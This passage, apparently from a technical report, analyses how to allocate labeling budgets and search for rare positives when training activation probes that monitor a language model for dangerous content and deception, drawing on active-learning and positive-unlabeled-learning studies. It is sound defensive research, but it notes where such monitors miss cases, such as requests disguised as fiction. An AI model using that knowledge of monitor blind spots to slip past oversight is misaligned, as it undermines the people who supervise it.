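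Slice Tuner beat an equal division even when it started with 30 examples per slice and the curves were visibly unreliable. After 500 more purchases, its loss was 0.475, compared with 0.508 for the equal division. However, Tae and Whang measured the losses on 500 validation examples per slice. A developer with ten positives for a concept might train a probe on five and test it on the other five. If the probe's true recall is 80 percent, the standard error of the measured recall is 18 percentage points. Several measurements this noisy can't determine a curve with four unknowns, or even two.

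The early part of a curve can also mislead when the measurements are accurate. If k is greater than 1, the curve is nearly flat at first and steepens later. Checkervarty saw this with conversations in which the assistant repeats an old answer. Probes trained on examples written specifically for those test sets performed at chance with 30 examples and were still improving at 540. An allocator that used only the results from the first 30 would treat more labels as useless and stop buying them, the same mistake it could make after a pilot sample without positives.

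It is safer to start every concept from the same assumption, such as 10 to 20 examples per kind, and depart from it only as evidence accumulates. A guaranteed minimum protects concepts whose curves rise slowly at first. Imprecision does little harm as long as positives cost about the same, as the 400-example calculation shows.

Labels for one task can also help with another. In *Label Budget Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, Sun, Sohn and colleagues (2023) trained one network to name the objects in an image and to outline them, and found that labels for naming objects also improved the outlines. Outlines cost 20 times as much to label as names. With the same budget, new labels improved performance by 14.2 to 21.3 percent depending on how the researchers split the money, and an equal split achieved 19.8 percent. With five tasks, an equal split gained 1.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent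 for a method that estimates diminishing returns and how much labels for one task help the others.

With many related tasks, a developer could divide the budget based on transfer alone. *Cascaded Transfer* (2026) arranges tasks in a tree and gives a task more budget if many others descend from it or if it differs greatly from its parent. This matched or beat an equal division, with the largest gains at low budgets. In a similar tree of concepts, "toxic chemicals" might sit above individual poisons. But separate probes on a finished model share no weights, so a label for one can't improve another unless the developer reuses the example or starts the second probe from the first. In a model like Steerling-8B, which learns all its concepts together, a label for one concept would affect the others more directly.

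### Precision when positives are rare

Most of these probe results come from test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, so they are a poor guide to how a probe would perform on ordinary traffic. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe flagged 43 percent of high-stakes conversations and 1 percent of the rest. On a balanced test set, about 98 percent of its flags are correct. At the same rates, only about one flag in 2,300 would be correct for a dangerous concept in the pool of 10 million passages.

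For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 230,000. Checkervarty's 14 test sets contain only 3,231 negatives in total, far too few to measure such a rate. A developer can instead check false alarms by running the probe over unlabeled passages and labeling only those that trigger it.

AUC hides this problem because it averages over all thresholds, but a monitor for a rare concept needs an extremely high one. Two probes with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many positives they catch at that threshold. For dishonest answers, once there were 50 to 150 positives, extra negatives barely improved AUC but still raised recall at a 1 percent false-alarm rate by 4.1 points. A half-gain size measured in AUC may therefore be too low for a monitor limited to a few false alarms per million passages.

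## How can examples of a rare concept be found?

A developer who spends the whole budget labeling randomly chosen examples for one dangerous concept finds about ten positives. Ranking the pool first and labeling from the top can find as many with a few thousand labels. The ranking may come from a keyword search, similarity to a known example or a rough probe. It can be inaccurate as long as positives land near the top far more often than they would by chance.

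### What a rough ranking is worth

Suppose a score puts half of a dangerous concept's 100 positives into the top 10,000 passages of the pool. Then 50 of those 10,000 are positive, or 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the whole pool. The score has raised the prevalence 500-fold. This factor is its enrichment:

enrichment = share of all positives in the selected group / share of the pool in the selected group

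The ratio here is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. If the developer labels 1,000 passages drawn at random from the top 10,000, they will find five positives on average, with about a 0.5 percent chance of finding none. Random sampling from the whole pool would need 500,000 labels to find five on average.

Labeling the entire top 10,000 for each of the ten dangerous concepts would take 100,000 labels, a tenth of the budget, and would find 500 positives. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen examples would find one.

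A score this good flags only 0.1 percent of the negatives, which is hard to achieve. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a recall of 43 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At those rates, the selected group would contain about 100,000 passages, 43 of them positive. This is a 43-fold enrichment, but labeling 1,000 of those passages would yield less than half a positive on average. False alarms matter more than recall here, because halving the recall halves the yield, while raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 percent cuts it by a factor of ten.

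### The active learning loop

The first positives can improve the ranking that found them. Active learning does this in a loop:

1. Start with a few labeled positives and negatives.
2. Train a probe on all the labels so far.
3. Score every unlabeled passage with the probe.
4. Choose a batch of passages according to the scores.
5. Label the batch and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The choice in step 4 depends on what the developer wants. In active learning proper, the goal is a better classifier, and the usual rule is uncertainty sampling. It picks the passages with the highest entropy:

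H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the probe's output, and H is largest when p is 0.5. The goal of active search is to collect as many positives as possible, and the usual rule, most-likely-positive selection, picks the passages with the highest p. If three passages have outputs of 0.02, 0.48 and 0.97, their entropies are 0.10, 0.69 and 0.13. Uncertainty sampling picks the second passage for labeling, and most-likely-positive selection picks the third.

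Uncertainty sampling can use up the labeling budget before finding a single positive example. As Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2020) explain in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning*, a classifier can't be uncertain about a class that is missing from its training data. If a probe has been trained only on negatives, the highest-entropy passages are just unusual, and labeling them as negatives makes the next probe more confident that the concept is absent.

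Even with a handful of positives, uncertainty sampling can start by labeling the wrong passages, because it picks those with probe outputs nearest 0.5. Suppose the developer trains a well-calibrated probe on equal numbers of positives and negatives. An output of 0.5 then means that the activation is as typical of negatives as of positives, so it is no evidence either way. If 1 in 100,000 passages in the pool is positive, a passage with this output has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being positive, the same as one drawn at random. A passage with an even chance of being positive would have an output of about 0.99999. The boundary moves toward the positives as the probe learns from negatives that resemble them, but this uses up labels. Most-likely-positive selection avoids this difficulty because it depends only on the order of the scores.

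### Finding the first positives

Both rules need seed examples, known positives that the search starts from. Labelers can look for them with a search engine, or the developer can write a description of the concept and rank passages by their similarity to it. Synthetic positives can also serve as seeds.

Keyword search takes little effort, but it is hard to predict which examples it will miss. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful keyword. Articles containing "birth control" lean heavily toward Catholic views of the subject, even though the phrase looks precise.

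Hartford and colleagues automated the search for seeds. They wanted examples of each meaning of a word, such as "bass" the fish and "bass" the low sound, and had one dictionary sentence for each meaning. Their method works as follows:

1. Convert the word, in each sentence where it occurs, into an embedding.
2. Measure the distance d between each embedding and that of the dictionary sentence.
3. Draw sentences for labeling with probability proportional to e^(−d/λ), where a smaller λ keeps the search closer to the example.
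4. Stop when the labeler finds the meaning, or when the labels show that it is almost certainly rarer than a chosen limit.
5. Continue with uncertainty sampling.

The researchers draw sentences at random, although working down a list sorted by distance would be simpler. This way, they know each sentence's chance of selection and can use it to correct their estimate of how common the meaning is.

They tested this on 21 words in Reddit comments. When the rare meaning appeared once for every 200 uses of the common one, their method's accuracy after 100 labels was 11 percent higher than random sampling's and 5 percent higher than that of uncertainty sampling without the search. The search made no significant difference for a third of the words. The gains also shrank at the most extreme imbalances, where even a good example sentence often failed to lead to another. Finding examples of the rare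 meaning was harder than learning from them. For "bass" and "bank", a search that always succeeded would have brought accuracy to between 80 and 90 percent with fewer than ten labels.

### Searching among neighbors

Scoring every example in each round becomes slow when the pool holds billions of them. Coleman and colleagues designed a shortcut called SEALS, which scores only the neighbors of already labeled examples. It needs an index that can quickly find the embeddings closest to a given one.

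1. Start with 5 positives and 95 randomly chosen negatives.
2. Look up the k nearest neighbors of each labeled example. These neighbors are the candidates.
3. Train a simple classifier on the labeled examples.
4. Label the candidate with the highest score, by either selection rule, and add its k nearest neighbors to the candidates.
5. Repeat step 4 until the batch has 100 labels, then return to step 3.

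The 2020 experiment used 611 image concepts from three collections. The most common concept appeared in about 1 in 500 images. The table shows the results for two of the collections, using most-likely-positive selection, 2,000 labels per concept and k = 100.

| | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Concepts | 450 | 153 |
| Images in the pool | 639,906 | 6.8 million |
| Average recall, scoring the whole pool | 74.5% | 35.1% |
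| Average recall, SEALS | 74.2% | 35.1% |
| Share of the pool that SEALS scored | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Computing time per concept, whole pool | 43 seconds | 285 seconds |
| Computing time per concept, SEALS | 12 seconds | 82 seconds |

Recall here is the share of a concept's positives in the pool that were labeled. Labeling 2,000 random examples would have found 0.3 percent of the positives in ImageNet and 0.03 percent in OpenImages. At the prices for text, 2,000 labels cost $2 from a model and $166 from crowdworkers.

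One of the rarest concepts, "lugger" (a type of sailing boat), closely matches the dangerous concepts in the running example in rarity. It had 103 positives among the 6.8 million images, and SEALS found about 55 of them, including the five seeds. If a search of text worked equally well, the developer could use 20,000 labels, 2 percent of the budget, to get about 55 positives for each of the ten dangerous concepts. Random sampling would find only one for each, even with the whole budget.

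The results varied widely between concepts, however. Recall was 84 percent for the Chartreux, a breed of cat, and 2 percent for "white". Coleman and colleagues linked each positive to the other positives among its nearest neighbors and looked at the groups that formed. The largest group held 91 percent of the images for Chartreux but only 3 percent for "white". When positives are this scattered, a few examples are little help in finding the rest. Scoring the whole pool found even fewer images of "white", so the neighbor shortcut did not cause the low recall. Budget also limits recall for more common concepts. "Cattle" had 5,995 positives, so 2,000 labels could find at most about a third of them.

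The third collection had 10 billion images. For eight concepts, including "sushi" and "bowling", SEALS found about 100 times as many positives as random sampling while scoring less than 0.1 percent of the images. Each selection round took seconds on one machine with 24 cores, whereas scoring all the images took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of cores. Nobody knows how many images of each concept the collection contains, so recall can't be calculated.

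SEALS did much worse in its one test on text. Of 14 million sentences from book reviews, 3.2 percent gave away the plot. With 2,000 labels, SEALS found 0.17 percent of these spoilers, or about 770. This is roughly ten times as many as random sampling would find, but the classifiers trained on them were no better than those trained on random labels. Spoilers are specific to their books, so their embeddings were very dissimilar. The average similarity between two spoilers was 0.004, compared with 0.36 between two examples of the same concept in OpenImages, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Instructions for making one poison are probably more similar to each other than spoilers are, but examples of deception may not be, because deception can concern any subject.

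SEALS saves computing time but not labels, and its shortcut is unnecessary in the running example. A linear probe for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation takes 4,096 multiplications per passage. Scoring all 10 million passages for all 1,000 concepts takes about 41 trillion multiplications, roughly as many as Llama-3-8B performs to process 26 passages of 200 tokens. The developer must first run the model over the pool once and save an averaged activation for each passage. These activations take up about 82 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Limiting the candidates becomes useful with billions of passages or slower classifiers.

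### Looking for the boundary by bisection

More positives don't always make a better classifier, because the most likely positives are often ones the classifier already recognizes. On ImageNet, labeling the images most likely to be positive found 17 percentage points more of the positives than uncertainty sampling did, but the two resulting classifiers ranked new images equally well. On a collection of 10 billion images, the same method produced poor classifiers, probably because it kept choosing near-duplicates.

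Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022), in *GALAXY*, looked for examples that are both uncertain and balanced between the classes. Their method sorts the pool by the classifier's score and then looks for the point in this order where positives give way to negatives:

1. Find the known positive and the known negative that are closest together in the order.
2. Label the example halfway between them.
3. If it is positive, it replaces the known positive. If it is negative, it replaces the known negative.
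4. Repeat until the two are adjacent.
5. Spend the rest of the batch on examples just above and just below this point, then retrain the classifier and sort again.

In a perfect ranking of the running example's pool, a dangerous concept's 100 positives are at the top, with the known positive first and the known negative last. The first label goes to the passage at rank 5 million and the second to the one at 2.5 million. Halving the rank each time, the first 16 labels are all negative, and the 17th, near rank 76, is positive. Six or seven more labels locate the boundary at rank 100, and from then on about half the labels are positive until the positives run out. Uncertainty sampling has no such guarantee. The researchers prove that an entire batch can be negative if an output of 0.5 falls in the wrong part of the ranking.

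Across eight imbalanced image tasks, GALAXY generally needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy. In one task based on house numbers, it reached 92 percent accuracy with 1,700 labels, while the next best method needed 2,500. But even the rarest class in these tasks made up about 1 percent of the data, so the 100 random labels GALAXY started from would contain one positive on average. For a dangerous concept, 100 random labels would have a 99.9 percent chance of containing no positives, so the developer would have to supply seed examples.

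A realistic ranking also has no clean boundary. If only 1 in 200 of the top passages is positive, nearly every passage at a halfway point is negative, so the bisection closes in on the one positive that the developer already knew. Wrong labels are also a problem, because GALAXY's guarantee for noisy labels holds only up to an error rate of δ divided by the number of bisection steps, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 24 steps and a 10 percent chance of failure, the limit is 0.4 percent, far below the 13 percent error rate of Oikarinen and colleagues' crowdworkers.

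### Starting from a foundation model's predictions

A large pretrained model, often called a foundation model, already knows something about most concepts, so a search can start from its predictions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, combine such a model with a small classifier in a method called PriorAL. For a yes-or-no concept, the combined probability is

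p = p_L p_f / (p_L p_f + (1 − p_L)(1 − p_f))

where p_L comes from the foundation model and p_f from the small classifier. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the combined probability is 0.79. PriorAL sends some of the least certain examples to human labelers and keeps the foundation model's answers for the examples on which the combination is confident. The small classifier then trains on both.

The paper reports that this saves more than half the labels. In one imbalanced image task, PriorAL's accuracy on the pool, averaged over the classes, was 67.9 percent after people had labeled 10 percent of it. None of the nine other active learning methods exceeded 65.9 percent with twice as many labels. But a classifier trained only on the foundation model's answers, with no human labels, reached 67.5 percent, so nearly all the advantage came from the foundation model rather than the search.

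On text, the foundation model was Llama-3.1-8B, and its answers were much weaker. On a set of questions sorted by type, training on its answers alone gave 43.0 percent. With a fifth of the labels, PriorAL scored 96.2 percent, compared with 95.4 percent for the best alternative. With a tenth, it scored 87.1 percent, below the best alternative's 89.1 percent. The rarest type made up 3.9 percent of the questions, and PriorAL's advantage was smaller for the rarer types.

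The older rules also did less well in these experiments. In another version of the question task, most-likely-positive selection scored 70.0 percent with a tenth of the labels, well below random sampling's 82.4 percent. GALAXY scored 89.2 percent, about the same as uncertainty sampling, but on news articles GALAXY was 9 points behind. These results don't support recommending a single rule for every concept, though a developer with almost no positives has little choice but to search for them first.

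PriorAL's correction for class imbalance could add many false positives to the training set when a concept is very rare. It multiplies each example's uncertainty by the size of its predicted class, relative to the largest class. If the foundation model flagged 10,000 passages in the running example as dangerous, PriorAL would multiply their uncertainty by about 0.001. With uncertainty that low, most of them would probably skip human labeling and enter the training set as positives, even if only 1 in 200 was correct.

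Ranking passages by the foundation model's score and labeling the top ones would be safer, but asking the model about one concept in all 10 million passages would cost $10,000 at a tenth of a cent per answer. That is ten times the price of the million labels. The developer needs a cheaper score to narrow down the passages first, such as similarity to a description of the concept or the output of a probe trained on a few seed examples.

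### Searches that find only what resembles their seeds

A search can look successful and still miss whole forms of a concept. Silcock and Löwe tested this on social media comments, using a training pool in which 1.34 percent of comments were hate speech against religious groups. They started each method with 50 hateful comments about Muslims and 50 other comments. The methods then had to find the pool's 240 hateful comments about other groups, including Jews, Christians and Hindus. Each method selected 100 comments per round, and the researchers repeated every experiment 25 times.

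With uncertainty sampling, the final classifier recognized only about one in 63 test comments about the groups missing from the seeds, fewer than with random sampling. The first classifier had learned to recognize hatred of Muslims but rated comments about the other groups as harmless with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling never selected them for labeling.

Discriminative active learning recovered 55 percent. This method trains a second classifier to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones, then chooses the examples least like those already labeled. It does not use the first classifier's predictions, so it can reach hateful comments that the first classifier wrongly labels as not hateful. Its overall score, which combines precision and recall, did not differ significantly from the best method's. A developer who looked only at overall scores would not have noticed how much the methods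 differed on the missing groups. Precision stayed below 20 percent for all the methods.

The bias did much less harm in a second task. The researchers combined world news and sports into one rare class and took all the seeds from world news, yet almost every method found the sports articles. Starting from one kind of example doesn't always keep a method from finding the others, but a developer can't tell in advance whether it will.

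Discriminative active learning would probably not help find examples of a dangerous concept. In the hate speech pool, about 1 comment in 130 belonged to a missing group, so even a search among comments unlike those already labeled would soon find some. When a concept appears in only 1 example in 100,000, almost all the unfamiliar examples are negatives, which is also why Coleman and colleagues' attempt to cover the pool evenly failed. Silcock and Löwe also tried a compromise that drew more heavily on comments the classifier already predicted to be hateful, but it recovered fewer of the missing groups than the plain version.

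The same failure can go unnoticed in the 500-fold calculation. Suppose that 60 of the 100 passages about making a poison are lab protocols, 30 are questions about doses and 10 are requests disguised as fiction. A score built from lab-protocol seeds might put 50 of the protocols into the top 10,000 and none of the questions or disguised requests. Enrichment would still be 500-fold, and 1,000 labels would yield five positives. A probe trained and tested on these positives could have excellent recall even though none of them is a question about doses.

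The developer can reduce this risk by listing the forms a concept takes and running a separate search for each, with its own seeds. Three searches of 1,000 labels for each of the ten dangerous concepts would take 30,000 labels, or 3 percent of the budget. No choice of seeds can guarantee finding forms that nobody thought of.

### Has anyone tested this on activation probes?

No published experiment appears to have tested active search with activation probes on concepts anywhere near as rare as 1 in 100,000. The closest is in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), which trained classifiers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to recognize groups of online comments, such as those that mention women or those that readers disagreed with. Uncertainty sampling reached a given accuracy with fewer labels than random sampling. For the "disagree" group, a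 small neural network achieved its best accuracy, 85.8 percent, with 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

Simpler classifiers needed more labels. A linear one took 3,500 to reach 81.0 percent on the same activations. It reached 83.0 percent with 1,000 labels when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero. A few hundred labels were enough for groups with telltale words, such as "female" and "christian", but "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000.

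Uncertainty sampling also beat discriminative active learning in this study, the reverse of what happened with the missing religious groups. The results are compatible because this study measured overall accuracy, while the hate speech result measured recall of forms that the seeds left out. A monitor for dangerous content needs high recall, so the hate speech result is more relevant, even though it doesn't involve activations.

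Tyagi and Heimersheim's results with one to ten positive examples give some indirect support for searching with probes, since a first search would find about that many. Larger models also tended to need fewer positives, at least for spam and among models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. However, they drew their positives at random from the available spam, whereas the first ten found by a search would tend to resemble one another and be less useful for training the probe.

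Simple statistics of the activations are unlikely to replace a trained probe for choosing examples. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) used measures such as the mean, variance and largest value of the activations to try to predict which worked example would help a model most when placed in its prompt. No measure had a correlation stronger than 0.33 with the model's performance, and most had almost none. Choosing examples for a prompt is a different task from choosing passages to label, but the result suggests that a search needs labels to learn which directions in the activations matter.

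## Which labels are worth buying: one concept or many at once, cheap or accurate?

After a search finds passages worth labeling, the developer still has to choose which concepts to ask about in each one and which labeler to pay. The choice of concepts can change the price of a label more than fourfold, and the choice of labeler can determine whether a rare concept's labels are usable.

### What one more question costs

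A model labeler reads the passage once, plus the text of every question. If the passage has 200 tokens and each question has 30, asking about k concepts together costs

tokens read per label = 200/k + 30

Asking one question takes 230 tokens, while asking fifty together takes 34 tokens per question. The model also writes an answer to each question. The table shows prices for GPT-6 Sol at five tokens per answer.

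| Concepts per prompt | Tokens read per passage | Tokens read per label | Price of a million labels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 230 | 230 | $510 |
| 10 | 500 | 50 | $150 |
| 50 | 1,700 | 34 | $118 |
| 1,000 | 30,200 | 30.2 | $110 |

Ten questions at a time already give 90 percent of the possible saving.

Several passages can also share a prompt. With b passages per prompt, the labeling model reads 200/k + 30/b tokens per label. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, cut costs by more than 80 percent by putting 25 tweets and four questions in each prompt. Their tweets were short, and their instructions were about 2,300 tokens long. With 200-token passages and a single 30-token question, putting 25 passages in each prompt would reduce the tokens read per label by only 13 percent.

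A developer who runs the labeling model can instead store its computation on the passage and reuse it for each question. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) did this for 24 emotions and tones in Polish texts, asking one yes-or-no question at a time. Each question then adds little computation beyond processing its own tokens, at least for short texts.

### Which concepts belong in the same prompt?

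Asking about many concepts in one prompt suits common concepts. A prompt that asks about 50 common concepts in a random passage uses 1,700 tokens and yields half a positive label on average, or one per 3,400 tokens. Asking about one concept at a time takes 23,000 tokens per positive label.

Labeling random passages for the ten dangerous concepts takes 5 million tokens per positive, even with a shared prompt, because nearly every answer is "no". If a search has produced a group in which 1 passage in 200 is positive, asking a single question about each passage takes 46,000 tokens per positive. Adding 49 unrelated questions would raise that to 340,000, and most of the extra tokens would be used to confirm negatives.

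Asking an extra question about a passage already in the prompt takes 30 tokens, while asking about a fresh passage takes 230. For a developer who wants as many positives as possible, the extra question is therefore worth asking if the concept is at least 30/230, or 13 percent, as likely to appear in this passage as in the best fresh one. A common concept meets this condition when the alternative is another random passage. A dangerous concept is only 0.2 percent as likely to appear in a random passage as in one from the search group, so questions about it belong in a separate prompt.

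The rule amounts to choosing individual cells in the table of passages and concepts. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) chooses only the passages, based partly on how uncertain a small model is about each concept, with more weight on concepts linked to many others. The labeling model then answers every concept for each chosen passage, so the results don't show how well choosing single cells would work. Answering every concept adds little reading when the list is short, but with 1,000 concepts the model would have to read 30,000 tokens of questions per passage.

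### Do long lists make the answers worse?

Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on 3,962 tweets that trained coders had labeled. Asking ten questions per prompt instead of one lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points for every model except GPT-5-nano, the weakest performer. Asking twenty-five lowered it by 1.6 to 6.1 points for the other seven models and by 15.5 for GPT-5-nano. When they padded a four-question prompt to the length of the 25-question one, accuracy didn't fall, so the loss came from the number of questions rather than the number of tokens.

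Together with the prices above, this favors prompts of about ten questions. The evidence is weaker for rare concepts, because the researchers scored only four of the 25 questions, most of the answers they scored were common, and accuracy barely changes when a labeler misses rare positives.

Langner and colleagues trained small models on labels from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, and compared asking about each label separately with asking for all labels in one answer. Separate questions gave a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on 21 of 24 labels with a 1-billion-parameter model, though often by little, and on 14 of 24 with an 8-billion-parameter model. It is therefore reasonable to spend some of the labeling budget on a separate question for a dangerous concept, where each positive is valuable.

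### Free tags, fixed lists and broad questions first

A list of 1,000 questions is too long for most prompts, so developers need another way to cover all the concepts.

| Method | Tokens read per passage | If a concept gets no "yes" |
|---|---:|---|
| Free tags | about 200, plus instructions | It may still be present |
| Full list | 30,200 | The labeler rejected it |
| Shortlist of 32 concepts | 1,160 | The labeler rejected it or never saw it |
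| 25 headings, then the 40 concepts under each of two headings | 3,550 | The labeler rejected it or its heading |

Free-form tags, as in the first step of Atlas, cost the same however many concepts there are, but the developer has to match them to a list afterward. *LabelMate* (2026) found that language models produced too many different labels for software issue reports.

The order in which a model writes its labels matters too. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that models listing several labels tend to suppress all but one at each step, so the probabilities at one step are a poor guide to how likely the other labels are. *Koa-decision* (2026) describes a model trained to spread its probability over all the relevant labels at once. But these probabilities add up to 1, so each concept scores lower in a passage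 that contains many.

A shortlist of likely concepts makes labeling cheaper, but it can exclude correct ones before the labeler sees them. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a test on European Union laws with a list of 100 concepts. The test used a similarity measure to shortlist the 32 concepts closest to each law, and these included only 31.2 percent of the correct ones, about the same as 32 chosen at random would have.

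Asking broad questions before finer ones has a similar weakness, because a labeler who misses a heading also misses the concepts under it. If a request for a poison is disguised as fiction, the labeler might answer "no" to "chemistry" and never see the question about poisons. A labeler who recognizes 90 percent of the relevant headings, and then 90 percent of the concepts under them, has an overall recall of 81 percent. *Leveraging Taxonomy and LLMs for Improved Multimodal Hierarchical Classification* (2025) notes that classifiers which consider the whole hierarchy at once avoid passing errors down but need more computation. The developer can avoid such misses by asking about dangerous concepts directly in every passage that a search for them returns.

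### Learning from positives and unlabeled passages

Free tags produce positives but no confirmed negatives, because the labeler may have overlooked a concept that is present. Counting missing tags as 0s would teach a probe to reject the overlooked positives.

Madsen and colleagues faced this problem when training the Atlas annotator. One part of their loss covered only the labels that were present. The annotator could minimize this part by assigning every concept to every passage, so they added a loss from positive-unlabeled learning, a family of methods for training without known negatives.

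The loss works by subtraction. Let π be the concept's prevalence, A the average penalty on positives labeled 1, and B the average penalty on negatives labeled 0. The developer wants to minimize πA + (1 − π)B but has no negatives from which to calculate B. The unlabeled passages are a mixture of both classes. If the developer labels them all 0, their average penalty is

U = πC + (1 − π)B

where C is the average penalty on positives wrongly labeled 0. Known positives give an estimate of C, so the missing term is U − πC, and the loss becomes

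πA + U − πC

Suppose a concept appears in 1 percent of passages, U is 0.05, and C is 3. The hidden positives account for 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 of U, which leaves 0.02 for the negatives.

A flexible network can exploit this formula by memorizing the known positives. If C rises to 9 while U stays at 0.05, the negatives' term becomes −0.04, but an average penalty cannot be negative. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) replaced the term with max(0, U − πC). In its test, a network learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. Errors on new images eventually rose again without the correction. The corrected network ended up with a lower test loss than one trained on 100 positives and 50 confirmed negatives.

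For a dangerous concept with π at 1 in 100,000 and C at 3, the subtraction removes only 0.00003. The small size of πA is a harder problem, because a probe can reach a low loss while ignoring the positives. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) reduces the penalty on examples the classifier already gets right, so that difficult ones count for more, and reports state-of-the-art results on imbalanced public datasets.

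All these calculations depend on which positives get labels. The basic version assumes that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives. But positives that look like negatives are less likely to be labeled, as Zavitsanos and Paliouras point out. If the labeler tags lab protocols but overlooks disguised requests, the estimate of C describes only the protocols.

### Why measured precision comes out too low

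Missing tags also distort the evaluation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages contain a concept, but only 30 of those are tagged. A detector flags 100 passages, of which 80 contain the concept but only 24 have the tag. If the other 76 are counted as false alarms, the detector's measured precision is 24 percent, although its true precision is 80 percent.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show how to correct this:

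true precision = prevalence × recall / share of passages flagged

The detector found 24 of the 30 tagged positives, so its estimated recall is 80 percent. Prevalence and the share flagged are both 1 percent, which gives the correct precision of 80 percent.

The correction is accurate only if its inputs are. If the developer's estimate of prevalence were double the true value, the formula would give a precision of 160 percent. If the tags favored obvious cases, the estimated recall would be too high, and so would the precision. AUC needs much less correction for a rare concept. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a measured AUC of 0.95 becomes about 0.955.

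### Small error rates ruin rare labels

Suppose a labeler catches 90 percent of positives and wrongly flags 1 negative in 1,000. If it labels the whole pool of 10 million passages for one concept, the share of flagged passages that are true positives depends heavily on how common the concept is.

| | Common (1 in 100) | Uncommon (1 in 1,000) | Dangerous (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positives caught | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90 |
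| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Share of "yes" labels that are correct | 90% | 47% | 0.9% |

These error rates are realistic for a good detector. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts and missed 9.7 percent of short requests for help with cyberattacks. It also flagged 5.4 percent of harmless security questions, so false alarms are concentrated among texts that resemble the target.

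Training can tolerate some wrong labels. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong ones:

| Wrong labels | Change in accuracy |
|---|---:|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 points |
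| 40%, at random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, each replaced by the option most easily confused with it | −7.4 points |

The first change is too small to distinguish from chance. Each row comes from a single training run on machine-written examples, and none of the classes was rare. But confusable errors did more than twice as much damage as random errors at the same rate, and a labeler's false alarms for a dangerous concept are likely to be confusable errors.

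If one in ten of the positive labels in a training set can be wrong, 90 true positives allow for ten false ones. With 10 million passages, the labeler could wrongly flag only one negative in a million. It is more practical to accept the 10,000 false alarms and have another labeler remove them.

### Repeating labels or checking the positives

In two-stage labeling, a cheap labeler reads every passage and a more accurate one checks those it flags. In this example, the more accurate labeler reads 10,090 passages instead of 10 million. Suppose the more accurate labeler catches 95 percent of positives and wrongly flags 1 negative in 10,000. Each cheap label costs $0.00051, and each more accurate one costs $0.028, about the price of a label from GPT-6 Astra with 500 tokens of reasoning.

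| Method | If the labelers' errors are unrelated | If their errors coincide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| One cheap label per passage | 90 true, 10,000 false | The same | $5,100 |
| Three cheap labels, majority vote | 97 true, 30 false | 90 true, 10,000 false | $15,300 |
| One careful label per passage | 95 true, 1,000 false | The same | $280,000 |
| Cheap label, then careful check of each "yes" | 86 true, 1 false | 90 true, 1,000 false | $5,400 |

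The two-stage method costs about a fiftieth as much as carefully labeling the whole pool. It removes at least as many false alarms and misses at most nine more positives. Labeling an example repeatedly is worthwhile only if the errors vary from one attempt to the next.

Having the same model label a text several times often doesn't make the labels more accurate. Langner and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label each text three times and took the majority answer. Its positive labels agreed with each other at a rate of 0.925, but with those of two human annotators at only about 0.81, so most disagreements with people would remain after the vote. Repetition may help more with rare labels, since the model assigned those less consistently.

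A different model may repeat the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Both kinds of model graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

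When a decision model called Jev made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the errors had been unrelated. More expensive models from the same companies did so 95 percent of the time. Majority votes didn't significantly improve on the best single judge either. Most of these criteria used rating scales, so the overlap may be smaller for yes-or-no questions about concepts. On one set of yes-or-no criteria for health advice, the language models repeated 44 percent of the other decision model's confident errors, compared with an expected 25 percent.

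Labelers may make the same mistakes partly because they follow the same instructions. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), two language models used the same written definitions to sort documents into categories such as "riot". Many of their errors were on the same documents, which is consistent with a shared source such as the definitions. Before paying for a second labeler, a developer should read some of the false alarms and clarify the definition. Weighting labelers by their reliability, as in Bayesian methods for combining ratings, can't correct a mistake they all make.

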